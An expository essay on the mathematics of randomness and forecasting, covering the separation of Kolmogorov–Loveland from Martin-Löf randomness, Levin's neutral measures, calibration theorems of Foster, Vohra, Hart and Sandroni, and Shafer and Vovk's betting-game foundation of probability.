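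Liu and Meng (2026) settled the question in November 2026 with *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, which proves that the two notions differ. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help develop the proof.

Their sequences contain hidden parity equations. Suppose three of the cards always show an even number of ones. A gambler who knows which three can turn over two without betting, work out the third and double the money bet on it. A test has an easier task, because it can check the equation after all three cards are face up. In the proof, the equations are hidden so well that gamblers find them too late to bet on them.

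For each block of equations, Liu and Meng start with a pool of r⁸ positions and a list of r²⁴ candidate systems, each with r equations on r² of the positions. With r = 1,000, specifying a candidate takes about 240 bits plus a fixed overhead, while fair tosses satisfy all of a given candidate's equations with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. A test can therefore cover every candidate and still have a tiny total probability. But each position occurs in at most about two in 10¹⁸ of the candidates, so a gambler doesn't know where to bet.

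To turn this into a bound on winnings, they scale down each gambler's bets so that the squares of the fractions staked add up to at most 1/2. They show that any gambler who could get rich before the scaling still can. Averaged over the candidates, the fractions staked on the positions of one block then add up to at most about 1.4/r². The blocks grow quickly enough that the total over all blocks is finite. Gains on the predictable cards are therefore bounded, and the other cards behave like fair tosses. The resulting sequence fails a Martin-Löf test, although no computable gambler gets rich on it, whatever order the gambler bets in.

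### Levin's reversal

So far the price has stayed at 0.50, and the aim has been to find outcomes that no gambler can exploit. A forecaster instead chooses the prices and has no control over the outcomes. In 1976 Leonid Levin, who had studied under Kolmogorov, asked whether some choice of probabilities would make every sequence pass the test.

This calls for a test that works with any probabilities. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) defines a test as a lower semicomputable function t of the sequence whose average is at most 1, like the payoff of a ticket worth at most a dollar. A sequence is random if no such ticket pays an infinite amount on it, and the paper shows that this gives the same random sequences as Martin-Löf's lists. Levin's *uniform tests* let the payoff depend on the probabilities too. If P is a *measure*,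 meaning a consistent assignment of probabilities to all finite strings, the ticket pays t(x, P) on the sequence x, and its average payoff under P must be at most 1 for every P.

A universal uniform test t exists for much the same reason that a universal supermartingale does. Levin proved that some measure N satisfies t(x, N) ≤ 1 for every sequence x. Gács, in *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, calls such a measure *neutral*. If the forecaster uses N, the holder of the universal ticket never makes a profit. Gács adds that no outcome could refute the hypothesis that the outcomes come from N. This would be a defect in a scientific hypothesis, but a forecaster facing a gambler wants this property.

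### The proof for a single bit

Suppose there is only one outcome, 0 or 1, and let p be the probability of 1. The ticket pays t(0, p) or t(1, p), both nonnegative, and its average payoff is at most 1:

(1 − p)·t(0, p) + p·t(1, p) ≤ 1 for every p between 0 and 1.

The proof also requires t to be *lower semicontinuous* in p. This means that if t(0, p) exceeds a number r at some price p, it also exceeds r at all prices close enough to p, and likewise for t(1, p). Every lower semicomputable test has this property. A program that works from approximations to p has read only finitely many digits when it establishes that the payoff exceeds r, so the payoff must also exceed r at nearby prices.

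The claim is that at some price p, neither payoff exceeds 1. Let A be the set of prices with t(0, p) ≤ 1 and B the set of prices with t(1, p) ≤ 1.

Every price belongs to A or B, because if both payoffs were greater than 1 at some p, their average would be greater than 1 too.

The price 0 belongs to A because the average payoff at p = 0 is t(0, 0). Likewise, the price 1 belongs to B.

Both sets are closed, meaning that each contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If a sequence in A had a limit p outside A, then t(0, p) would be greater than 1. By lower semicontinuity, t would also be greater than 1 at all nearby prices, including some members of A, which is impossible. The same argument applies to B.

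Now let s be the largest price in A, which exists because A is closed and not empty. If s = 1, then s is also in B. If s is less than 1, all prices above s are outside A and therefore in B. These prices come arbitrarily close to s, and B is closed, so s is in B. In both cases t(0, s) ≤ 1 and t(1, s) ≤ 1, which proves the claim.

The rule "buy one share below 0.50, sell one share otherwise" shows why lower semicontinuity matters. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and follows it at price p ends with 1 − p dollars if the outcome is 0 and 2 − p if it is 1 when p is below 0.50, and with 1 + p or p dollars respectively when p is 0.50 or higher. If the outcome is 1 with probability p, the average payoff is 1 at every price, but one of the two payoffs always exceeds 1, so Forecaster has no safe price. The rule is not a legitimate test because its payoff is not lower semicontinuous. If the outcome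 is 0, it pays 1.50 dollars at 0.50 but only about 0.50 just below. To keep the jump and meet the condition, the gambler would have to accept at most 0.50 dollars at the price 0.50, whatever the outcome. This gives up at least half the average payoff there and makes 0.50 a safe price.

### Many outcomes

With more outcomes there is no largest price to look for, so the proof uses a theorem from combinatorics instead. The ways of dividing probability among three sequences a, b and c form a triangle, with all the probability on one sequence at each corner. A point has the colour a if the ticket pays at most 1 on the sequence a at those probabilities, and likewise for b and c. A point can have several colours. It has at least one, because the ticket's average payoff is at most 1 and so the three payoffs cannot all be greater than 1. Each corner has the colour of its own sequence. A point on the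 edge between a and b has the colour a or b, since c has no probability there and does not affect the average.

We now cut the triangle into many small triangles and choose one colour for each of their corners, using only the two colours just described for corners on the edges. *Sperner's lemma* guarantees that some small triangle has corners of all three colours. As the cuts become finer, such triangles gather around some point, which has all three colours because the coloured regions are closed. With the probabilities at that point, the ticket makes no profit on a, b or c.

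A version of the lemma covers any finite number of sequences. To extend it to all sequences, Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues use the fact that the space of measures is *compact*. This means that if every finite group of sets in a collection of closed sets has a point in common, then the whole collection does. Here that common point is a neutral measure.

Other proofs use a fixed point. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (Canel, 2026) follows one by Adam Day and Joseph Miller. In Canel's account, a test takes a measure P as the hypothesis and produces rival probabilities, which may add up to less than 1. The test then maps P to the set of all measures that give every string at least as much probability as the rival does. If these sets have a suitable shape and vary suitably with P, a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some measure belongs to its own set. That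 measure fits every sequence at least as well as the rival that the test derives from it. Kakutani's theorem applies only in finitely many dimensions, so Canel first considers tests that look at strings up to some length and then uses compactness.

The result can fail when the space of outcomes is not compact, for example when the outcome can be any natural number. Gács defines a ticket that pays k dollars on the number x, where k is the largest whole number such that the numbers below x have a total probability of more than 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The average payoff is at most 1 dollar, but for every choice of probabilities the payoff grows without limit as x grows. If 0, 1, 2 and so on have the probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the outcome 20 pays 19 dollars. The forecaster cannot avoid this, because the probabilities of larger and larger numbers must approach zero. Adding "infinity" as one more outcome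 makes the space compact, and a neutral measure then exists.

### Why no program can compute a neutral measure

No program can compute a neutral measure to arbitrary precision. If a program could compute such a measure N, another program could build a sequence bit by bit, always choosing a next bit to which N gives a probability of at most 2/3. One of the two bits always has a probability of at most 1/2, and the margin up to 2/3 lets the program choose safely from approximations. The sequence would be computable, so a computable gambler could stake everything on its next bit in each round, multiplying the capital by at least 1.5 each time. Starting with one dollar, the gambler would have more than 11 million dollars after 40 rounds. The universal test takes account of this gambler, so the test's payoff on the sequence would be infinite, and N would not be neutral.

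The same trick does not work against a neutral measure that no program can compute. Against computable prices, the gambler can prepare the whole sequence beforehand, but here the gambler would have to derive it from the prices themselves. While the probability of a one is between 1/3 and 2/3, either bit is a legitimate choice, so a rule that picks the bit from the price must switch abruptly somewhere, like the rule that buys below 0.50 and sells otherwise.

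A neutral measure must give a positive probability to every computable sequence, such as the binary digits of pi, or else a gambler who bets on that sequence would get rich. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so it can be positive only if the probability of the correct next bit tends to 1. Someone who used a neutral measure to forecast would therefore learn to predict any computable sequence, without knowing in advance which one it was.

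Levin's paper contains no proofs, and Gács reports that he could not verify every result, though he reproduced most of them with a changed definition of a test. Levin had put extra conditions on his tests, which let him obtain a neutral assignment of probabilities that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. These probabilities possibly add up to less than 1. A typical consequence of the conditions is that a sequence that is random for two measures is also random for their average. Gács considered this consequence doubtless reasonable but the conditions somewhat arbitrary. He proved that without them, no neutral measure on the natural numbers with infinity added is lower semicomputable. *Predictions as statements and decisions* concludes that the extra conditions ease the problem of computing a neutral measure but do not solve it.

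The existence proof works for any test that satisfies the two conditions on t, not only the universal test, and some of these tests are simple enough for a program to evaluate. In *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues credit Levin with the original version of the lemma that later allowed forecasters to avoid losing in any round to bets that vary continuously with the forecast.

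## 1982 to 2003: calibrated forecasts without knowledge of the future

Levin's neutral measure passes every test, but no program can compute it. In the 1980s statisticians took up a much easier test from weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 30% on many days, it should rain on about 30% of those days. A forecaster who passes this test at every probability is *well calibrated*. In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be well calibrated, whatever the weather turns out to be.

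### What a Bayesian expects

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the British statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster assigns probability one to being well calibrated. Such a forecaster starts with one probability distribution over everything that might happen and works out each day's forecast from that distribution and the events so far.

The theorem covers any rule for selecting days that decides whether to include a day before its outcome is known. The rule may use the forecast, for example by selecting days with forecasts near 30%. If the selection never ends, then with probability one the difference between the share of rainy days among those selected and the average forecast on them goes to zero. Von Mises had required the same with a fixed probability in place of the forecasts. The forecaster expects this because buying one share on each selected day,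 at prices the forecaster considers fair, should gain nothing on average.

Dawid saw a problem in this certainty. Suppose that each evening a forecaster announces a temperature that tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80 days out of 100. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the results are equivalent to 100 independent tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of 80 or more heads is below one in a billion. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts are too low. But a coherent forecaster has already taken all past errors into account, and shifting the forecasts further would mean holding two probabilities for one event. Dawid concluded that coherent forecasters must dismiss the possibility that they are miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. He thought no realistic forecaster would be so confident.

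The certainty would be harmless if some distribution gave calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid thought this doubtful but did not rule it out.

### The adversary

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that no prior is calibrated under every possible distribution of the data. He let the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, it rains with probability x + 1/2, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. A forecast of 0.30 makes the chance of rain 80%, and a forecast of 0.60 makes it 40%. No forecast equals the chance it produces, so the frequency of rain on the days with any repeated forecast settles on a value other than the forecast. Dawid's comment, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, is on the next page of the journal.

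The adversary can follow a deterministic rule. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives the simplest such rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2.

To see how much damage this does, group the days by forecast. Suppose that in T days Forecaster announces d on n(d) days, of which r(d) are rainy. The *calibration score* is the average distance between forecast and frequency, with each forecast weighted by how often Forecaster uses it:

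K = Σ (n(d)/T) · |r(d)/n(d) − d|, summed over all forecasts d.

For example, suppose Forecaster announces a 0.20 probability of rain on 60 days, 18 of them rainy, and 0.70 on 40 days, 26 of them rainy. The frequencies of rain are 0.30 and 0.65, so the score is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Some authors square the distances, which gives 0.007. One version tends to zero exactly when the other does.

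The adversary makes it rain on every day when the forecast d is below 1/2, so the error on those days is 1 − d, which is more than 1/2. It keeps all other days dry, so the error on those days is d, which is at least 1/2. The calibration score is therefore at least 1/2 after any number of days, and the squared version is at least 1/4.

Learning from experience doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose Forecaster announces (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n, which is the fraction Ville's gambler staked on heads. If the weather alternates between dry and rainy, starting with a dry day, the forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. It rains on half the days and the average forecast approaches 1/2, so the forecasts look accurate on average. But it never rains after a forecast of 1/2 and always rains after a lower one. A gambler who buys one share when the forecast is below 0.50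 and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents every day.

### Foster and Vohra's theorem

The adversary must know today's forecast before deciding today's weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra prevented this by letting Forecaster draw each forecast at random. They proved that Forecaster has a method such that, for every ε > 0 and every sequence of outcomes, the probability that the calibration score is below ε tends to one as the number of days grows. This probability comes only from Forecaster's random draws, and the result requires no assumptions about the weather.

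Reality may know Forecaster's method, all past weather and forecasts, and the probabilities with which Forecaster will draw today's number, but it must decide the weather before it learns the number drawn. If it sees that number first, it can again make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and the randomness has no effect. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* makes the same point about a version of the game in which Nature responds only to the probability that the forecaster announces each day.

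This secrecy condition is mild for weather, since clouds do not react to forecasts. It is stricter for elections or bank runs, because people may read the forecast before they act. It cannot be met for a sentence of logic that refers to its own price.

Foster and Vohra circulated the result in 1991. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result could not be true, and it took seven years to appear.

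### Hart's minimax proof

Sergiu Hart, a game theorist in Jerusalem, found a short proof in 1995 while attending a lecture by Foster. The proof treats forecasting as a finite game lasting T days. Each day, Reality chooses rain or no rain while Forecaster chooses one of the N forecasts 1/(2N), 3/(2N), ..., (2N − 1)/(2N). For N = 10 these are 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. Both players remember all past choices, but neither sees the other's choice for the current day. Forecaster tries to minimize the final calibration score, and Reality tries to maximize it.

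John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 allows the order of play to be swapped in finite games. Suppose that, for every strategy of Reality, including random ones, Forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected score at or below some number. Then Forecaster has a single random strategy that does so against all of Reality's strategies. This kind of inference is normally a fallacy. As Hart remarks, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. It is valid here because both players have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. It is therefore enough to show that Forecaster has a good reply to any strategy of Reality that is already known.

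If Forecaster knows Reality's strategy, the game is easy. Before each day, Forecaster works out the probability q of rain from the strategy and everything that has happened so far, and announces the nearest of the N permitted numbers. This leaves two kinds of error.

*Rounding.* The nearest permitted number is at most 1/(2N) away from q, so rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the score.

Luck adds to the score because the number of rainy days would differ from its expected value even if the forecasts were exact. Take the days on which Forecaster announces d and add up the differences y − q, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not, and q is the probability of rain. Given the past, each difference has mean zero and variance at most 1/4, so the total has variance at most a quarter of the expected number of such days. For 100 days, the total is typically between −5 and 5. The bound on the sum of the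 totals' absolute values over all N forecasts is largest when Forecaster uses each forecast equally often, on T/N days, so the sum is at most N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT) on average. Dividing by T shows that luck adds at most ½√(N/T) to the score on average.

If the horizon T is at least N³, then ½√(N/T) is at most 1/(2N), and the expected score is at most 1/(2N) + 1/(2N) = 1/N.

With ten permitted forecasts and 1,000 days, Forecaster can thus guarantee an expected score of at most 0.10. To guarantee 0.01, Forecaster needs a hundred permitted forecasts and a million days. Later authors have found better rates. To cover an endless sequence, Forecaster can play the games for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, one after another. The errors of separate games at worst add up, and any unfinished game is a small part of the whole, so the expected score tends to zero.

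The proof shows that a good strategy exists but doesn't identify one. With ten forecasts and 1,000 days, a strategy without randomness must specify a forecast for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 possible weather records. The number of such strategies is a 1 followed by about 10³⁰¹ zeros, so nobody can solve the game by going through them all.

### Foster's algorithm

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a very simple explicit method. Forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and always announces the midpoint of one of them. With m = 10, the forecast 0.45 stands for the interval from 0.40 to 0.50. Each day Forecaster checks the record of each forecast.

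If there is a forecast that Forecaster has never used, or one whose interval contains the frequency of rain on the days Forecaster used it, Forecaster announces it. If it rains every day and Forecaster tries the lowest forecasts first, the first nine are too low, and Forecaster announces 0.95 from the tenth day on.

Otherwise every forecast has a bad record. It must have rained too often after the lowest forecast, because a frequency cannot be below 0, and too rarely after the highest. So there are two neighbouring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Forecaster chooses between these two at random, and the larger the error of one, the more likely Forecaster is to announce the other.

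Suppose it has rained on 12 of the 20 days when Forecaster announced 0.45. That is 2 more than the 10 rainy days that would be the most allowed for the frequency to stay in its interval. Suppose it has also rained on 12 of the 30 days when Forecaster announced 0.55, which is 3 fewer than the minimum of 15. Forecaster now announces 0.45 with probability 3/5 and 0.55 with probability 2/5.

| Forecast drawn | Probability | Errors if it rains | Errors if it stays dry |
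|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3/5 | 2.5 and 3 | 1.5 and 3 |
| 0.55 | 2/5 | 2 and 2.5 | 2 and 3.5 |

The squares of the errors now add up to 2² + 3² = 13. Tomorrow the expected sum is 13.25 whether it rains or stays dry. Neither outcome can raise it much, because weather that increases one neighbour's error reduces the other's.

In general, the expected sum of squares rises by at most 1 a day, so after T days it is at most T. The expected sum of the errors is then at most √(mT), or √(m/T) as a share of all days. The frequency can also differ from the midpoint within an interval, which adds at most 1/(2m) to the score. With ten intervals, 4,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected score of 0.10. Foster derived his guarantee from a theorem by David Blackwell, which extends the minimax idea to games where a player wants to keep several quantities low at once. According to Foster, the algorithm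 is almost identical to the first one he and Vohra found in 1991, which had a very long proof.

Forecaster chooses each forecast to balance past errors, not to predict the outcome, so Foster and Hart suggest the name "backcasting". *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) likewise describes such methods as bookkeeping.

Forecaster always randomizes between two neighbouring forecasts, so the randomness hides only a small difference. Forecaster still needs it, since Reality could otherwise respond to 0.45 with rain and to 0.55 with dry weather. This problem arises because the score treats neighbouring forecasts as unrelated. From 2004 onwards, several researchers showed that Forecaster needs neither randomness nor secrecy if the score pools nearby forecasts continuously.

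### What calibration reveals about an expert

Many people had regarded good calibration as a sign of expertise, or at least as a minimum requirement for it. Foster and Vohra's theorem showed that it is not evidence of any knowledge of the weather. Very different forecasts can also be perfectly calibrated. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while the other forecasts 50% every day, and both have a perfect calibration score of zero.

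The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does distinguish the two forecasters. It is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) explains that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration score and a second term, *refinement*, which is low if the forecaster has sorted the days into groups with nearly uniform weather. Forecaster can always bring the first term close to zero, but not the second, so Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score.

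The Brier score can be used to compare experts, but not to establish whether a single expert forecasts well. A score of 0.25 may come from ignorance or from knowing that a coin is fair. The best possible score depends on how predictable the events are, which the examiner would have to know beforehand. Foster and Vohra (2011) make this objection to all such scores in *Calibration*.

A calibrated forecast can miss simple patterns. If two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever, a constant forecast of 0.50 is calibrated over all days, over the odd-numbered days and over the even-numbered days, but not over the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. An examiner could therefore require calibration on many subsequences, chosen by rules like Church's computable selection rules. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that Forecaster can pass this test too without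 knowing the future. For any countable collection of such rules, Forecaster has a random method that is calibrated on all of them at once, whatever the outcomes. The collection can include every rule that a computer program can carry out.

### Sandroni's theorem

In the same year Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the conclusion from calibration to tests of any form. A test here passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and outcomes of a fixed number of days. The only requirement is that a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities, whatever they are, passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Sandroni proved that for every such test, someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can use a random method of forecasting that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

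A one-day test shows why. With ε = 0.05, the test can fail a forecaster who announces 0.05 or less when it rains, or 0.95 or more when it doesn't. If it failed almost any other forecast, it would fail some honest forecaster too often, so an ignorant forecaster can always pass by announcing 0.50.

For longer tests the proof resembles Hart's. Forecaster tries to pass the test and Reality tries to prevent it. If Forecaster knew Reality's strategy, announcing the correct probabilities would be enough, by the requirement on the test. This holds even if Reality chooses at random among several probability distributions, because their mixture is also a probability distribution and Forecaster can use it. Forecaster may here announce any number between 0 and 1, so Sandroni used Ky Fan's minimax theorem, which does not require finitely many strategies. The theorem yields a single randomized method that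 works against every sequence.

Ville's gamblers provide such tests. Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 dollar, never goes into debt, and follows a known betting strategy for a fixed number of days. Forecaster fails the test if Skeptic's capital ever reaches 20 dollars. By Ville's inequality, a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities passes with probability at least 95%. By Sandroni's theorem, an ignorant forecaster can therefore also pass with probability at least 95% by drawing forecasts at random, provided that Reality doesn't see them in time to react.

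Keeping the test secret offers little protection. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster who doesn't know which test will be used can treat it as one chosen at random from known tests, and the theorem still applies.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass

The theorem assumes that the test ends after a fixed time and uses only the forecasts actually announced, that the outcomes may follow any probabilities, and that there is a single forecaster with unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra (2011) survey what happens when each assumption fails.

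In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg dropped the time limit and required the forecaster to state a complete probability distribution over infinite sequences. Their test assigns to each distribution a small set of sequences that has probability one under that distribution, and the forecaster fails if the actual sequence is outside the set. Few other distributions give the set any probability. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found that a random method can pass the original test, but Dekel and Feinberg used the continuum hypothesis to construct a modified version that no ignorant forecaster can pass. Olszewski and Sandroni later replaced that hypothesis with the axiom of choice. They also constructed a test that fails every ignorant forecaster after finitely many days, though the number of days depends on the forecaster and can be extremely large.

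These tests have little practical use. Besides the wait, they rely on what the forecaster would have announced after weather that never occurred, and a meteorological office records only its actual forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that the impossibility returns when a test can use only actual forecasts, even if the test takes infinite time to pass someone. Shmaya (2008) extended this result to every *Borel* test, a class that covers any test likely to arise in practice.

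Restricting the probabilities that might govern the outcomes is more useful. Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Jonathan Weinstein assumed that a forecaster can learn these probabilities from data and that new data eventually have little effect on predictions about the distant future. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which the learning will be over. Informed forecasters pass, and nobody else can. However, the examiner must assume something about the world before the test begins, and may fail an honest forecaster if that assumption is wrong.

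Testing several experts together can also expose ignorant ones. Feinberg and Colin Stewart's test requires each expert to be calibrated on the days when the other experts make a particular forecast, and an ignorant expert cannot reliably pass if one of the others knows the truth. However, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if a test must select any expert who knows the truth, several ignorant experts can all pass it without coordinating.

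In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Vohra limited the forecaster's computing time. Their test treats the outcomes as the binary digits of a large number followed by a list of its factors. Checking the factors is easy, so the test runs in time proportional to the number of outcomes. If a correct list appears, the test fails any forecaster who did not give it a high probability. A forecaster who knows the process behind the outcomes passes, but one who doesn't would have to factor the number. If factoring large numbers takes more than polynomial time, no polynomial-time forecaster can pass this test without knowing the process, although by Sandroni's theorem a slower one can. Foster and Vohra conclude that when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, one should doubt whether the forecasts are reliable.

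## 2001: Shafer and Vovk's betting game as a foundation for probability

Some tests that ignorant forecasters cannot pass depend on what a forecaster would have announced if the weather had been different. Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) proposed a way of judging statistical methods that does not need this information. A method forecasts each observation just before it arrives, and the examiner looks only at the forecasts and outcomes. In 1999 Dawid and Vovk turned this idea into a betting game, and Shafer and Vovk's 2001 book *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* made the game a foundation for probability theory.

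### The prequential principle

In *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid explains that the name of his approach combines "predictive" and "sequential". The approach's basic rule, the *prequential principle*, is that an evaluation of a forecaster may depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed.

Common statistical tests break this rule. Dawid and Vovk give the example of a quantity that turns out to be 4 every day. Ann's model makes each value half of the previous one plus random noise, while Bob's scatters the values independently around 2. From the second day on, both announce the same forecast, a bell curve around 2 with variance 1. A significance test of the value on day 100 might use the probability, before any data, that this value would be 4 or more. That probability is 0.027% in Ann's model and 2.3% in Bob's, so the test gives different results for identical forecasts.

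The principle alone does not make a test sensible, since a test that passes everybody satisfies it. A good test should also rarely fail a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. Dawid and Vovk noticed that many tests, including calibration, meet this requirement whatever the true probabilities are, so the examiner need not know them. To explain why, they introduced a player who bets against the forecaster. The guarantees of a betting strategy that uses only announced prices and outcomes cannot depend on unannounced probabilities. Dawid had already suggested in 1985 that forecasts agree with outcomes if no computable gambler who bets at the forecast prices makes unlimited gains. This extends computable randomness from a fixed price of 0.50 to prices that change every round.

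### Almost sure events and upper probability

The game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality is the same as before, except that the outcome, and so the payoff of a share, may now be any number from 0 to 1. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, a chapter of their book, assume nothing about where prices and outcomes come from. The prices may come from a physical theory, a market, or a weather office that plans no further ahead than tomorrow's forecast. Reality may be an opponent who sees the bets and picks outcomes to make Skeptic lose, or just a name for whatever happens. A strategy for Skeptic that works against hostile opponents also works when they aren't hostile.

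An event in this game is any property of the full record of prices and outcomes. An event happens *almost surely* if Skeptic has a strategy that starts with 1 dollar, never risks bankruptcy, and makes the capital grow to infinity whenever the event fails.

The *upper probability* of an event is the smallest starting capital with which Skeptic can guarantee having at least 1 dollar if the event happens, without risking debt. (Strictly, it is the lower limit of such amounts, and may not itself be enough.) The *lower probability* is 1 minus the upper probability that the event does not happen. If Forecaster prices rain tomorrow at 0.30, its upper and lower probabilities are both 0.30.

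Upper and lower probabilities can differ when a price gives only partial information. Suppose the outcome is the fraction of the sky that clouds will cover tomorrow, Forecaster prices it at 0.50, and the event is that clouds cover at least 0.8 of the sky. With 0.625 dollars, Skeptic can buy 1.25 shares, which pay at least 1 dollar if the event happens. No smaller amount is enough, so the upper probability is 0.625. The lower probability is 0 because Skeptic must start with a whole dollar to secure a dollar if the cover stays below 0.8, since no bet brings a gain when the cover is exactly 0.50.

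Before Forecaster announces a price for tomorrow, rain tomorrow has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, because the price could be anything. Even then, some events defined by comparing prices with outcomes over many rounds happen almost surely.

### A betting proof of the law of large numbers

In its simplest form, the strong law of large numbers is the theorem that the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin almost surely converges to 1/2. The game replaces the assumption that the coin is fair with a rule that Skeptic may bet any amount on either side at even odds.

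Let x(i) be 1 if toss i lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. The share of heads converges to 1/2 exactly when the average of the x(i) converges to 0. Skeptic opens an account with 1 dollar and bets a fixed fraction e of it on heads in every toss, with e at most 1/2. After n tosses the account holds

K(n) = (1 + e·x(1)) · (1 + e·x(2)) · ... · (1 + e·x(n)).

This product is never negative. With e = 0.1, each head multiplies the account by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, 1 dollar grows to 1.1⁶⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 4.50 dollars. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it grows to about 3.4 million dollars.

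Now suppose that the account never exceeds some amount C. Then the sum of the logarithms ln(1 + e·x(i)) never exceeds ln C. For every t of at least −1/2, ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t². Putting t = e·x(i), so that t² = e², gives

e·(x(1) + ... + x(n)) − e²n ≤ ln C.

Dividing by en shows that the average of the x(i) is at most e + ln C/(en). The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the account stays bounded only if Reality keeps the long-run average at or below e. For e = 0.1, that is at most 55% heads. The bound is slightly loose, since this account starts to grow at about 52.5% heads.

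No single account makes money on every bias. If 5,100 of 10,000 tosses land heads, the account with e = 0.1 loses almost everything, while one with e = 0.02 grows to about 7.40 dollars. Skeptic therefore divides the starting dollar among infinitely many accounts with e = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with one set for bets on heads and another for bets on tails. If the average does not converge to 0, it keeps returning to values more than some fixed distance above 0, or more than that distance below 0. One of the accounts for bets in that direction has an e smaller than this distance, so its capital is unbounded. As with Ville's merged gambler, the total capital is then unbounded.

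The capital might still rise to ever higher peaks and fall back in between, but the definition requires it to tend to infinity. To prevent this, Skeptic runs infinitely many copies of the whole strategy. Half the dollar goes to a copy that stops betting once it has doubled its money, a quarter to one that stops once it has quadrupled its money, an eighth to one that stops at eight times its money, and so on. If the original strategy's capital is unbounded, every copy eventually stops with at least 1 dollar, so the total tends to infinity, which completes the proof.

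The theorem covers every sequence, including those that Reality chooses after seeing the bets. Either the share of heads converges to 1/2 or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich.

When prices change, the same proof, with x(i) replaced by the difference between the outcome and its price, shows that the average difference almost surely converges to 0. Shafer and colleagues add that Skeptic can apply this to selected prices. If Skeptic bets only when the price is between 0.29 and 0.31, and this happens infinitely often, the average outcome in those rounds almost surely settles into the same range. Unlike Dawid's 1982 theorem, this result needs no prior distribution, and it gives Skeptic an explicit way to profit from poor calibration.

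Shafer and Vovk apply the law to the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade shares in election results. If the market prices the Democratic candidate's victory before every US presidential election, then either the average price approaches the frequency of Democratic victories or a trader can become infinitely rich while risking 1 dollar. This assumes that elections go on forever and trading costs nothing. A trader who may buy but not sell can enforce only half of the law, namely that the average outcome does not exceed the average price in the long run.

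The proof describes Skeptic's bets explicitly, and a program can compute them. Shafer and Vovk also asked whether Skeptic can win the coin game with a strategy whose nth bet takes only polynomial time to compute.

### The finite version

Nobody becomes infinitely rich in practice, so Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, also gives a version for a fixed number of rounds N. For coin tosses, let Z be the number of heads minus the number of tails so far. Before each toss, Skeptic bets 2Z/N dollars on heads, or on tails if Z is negative. Starting from 1 dollar, the capital after n tosses is

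1 + (Z² − n)/N.

Skeptic's capital is never negative, because n is at most N, and it ends at Z²/N. With 2,000 tosses, either heads make up between 45% and 55% of the total or Skeptic finishes with at least 20 dollars. The upper probability of a share outside that range is therefore at most 1/20. Shafer (2006), in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability*, states the general rule that N = C/ε² rounds are enough for Skeptic to guarantee that either he finishes with C dollars or the average of the x(i) is within ε of zero.

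This strategy works against a bias in either direction, but it earns much less than a well-chosen fixed fraction. If 600 of 1,000 tosses land heads, it turns 1 dollar into 40 dollars, while betting the fixed fraction e = 0.1 turns 1 dollar into 3.4 million dollars.

### Cournot's principle

These theorems establish what Skeptic can achieve, but predicting how an actual coin will land requires the further assumption that Skeptic will not get rich. Shafer and Vovk keep this assumption outside the mathematics, so that a user can accept it for a casino's roulette wheel and reject it for a fortune teller's forecasts.

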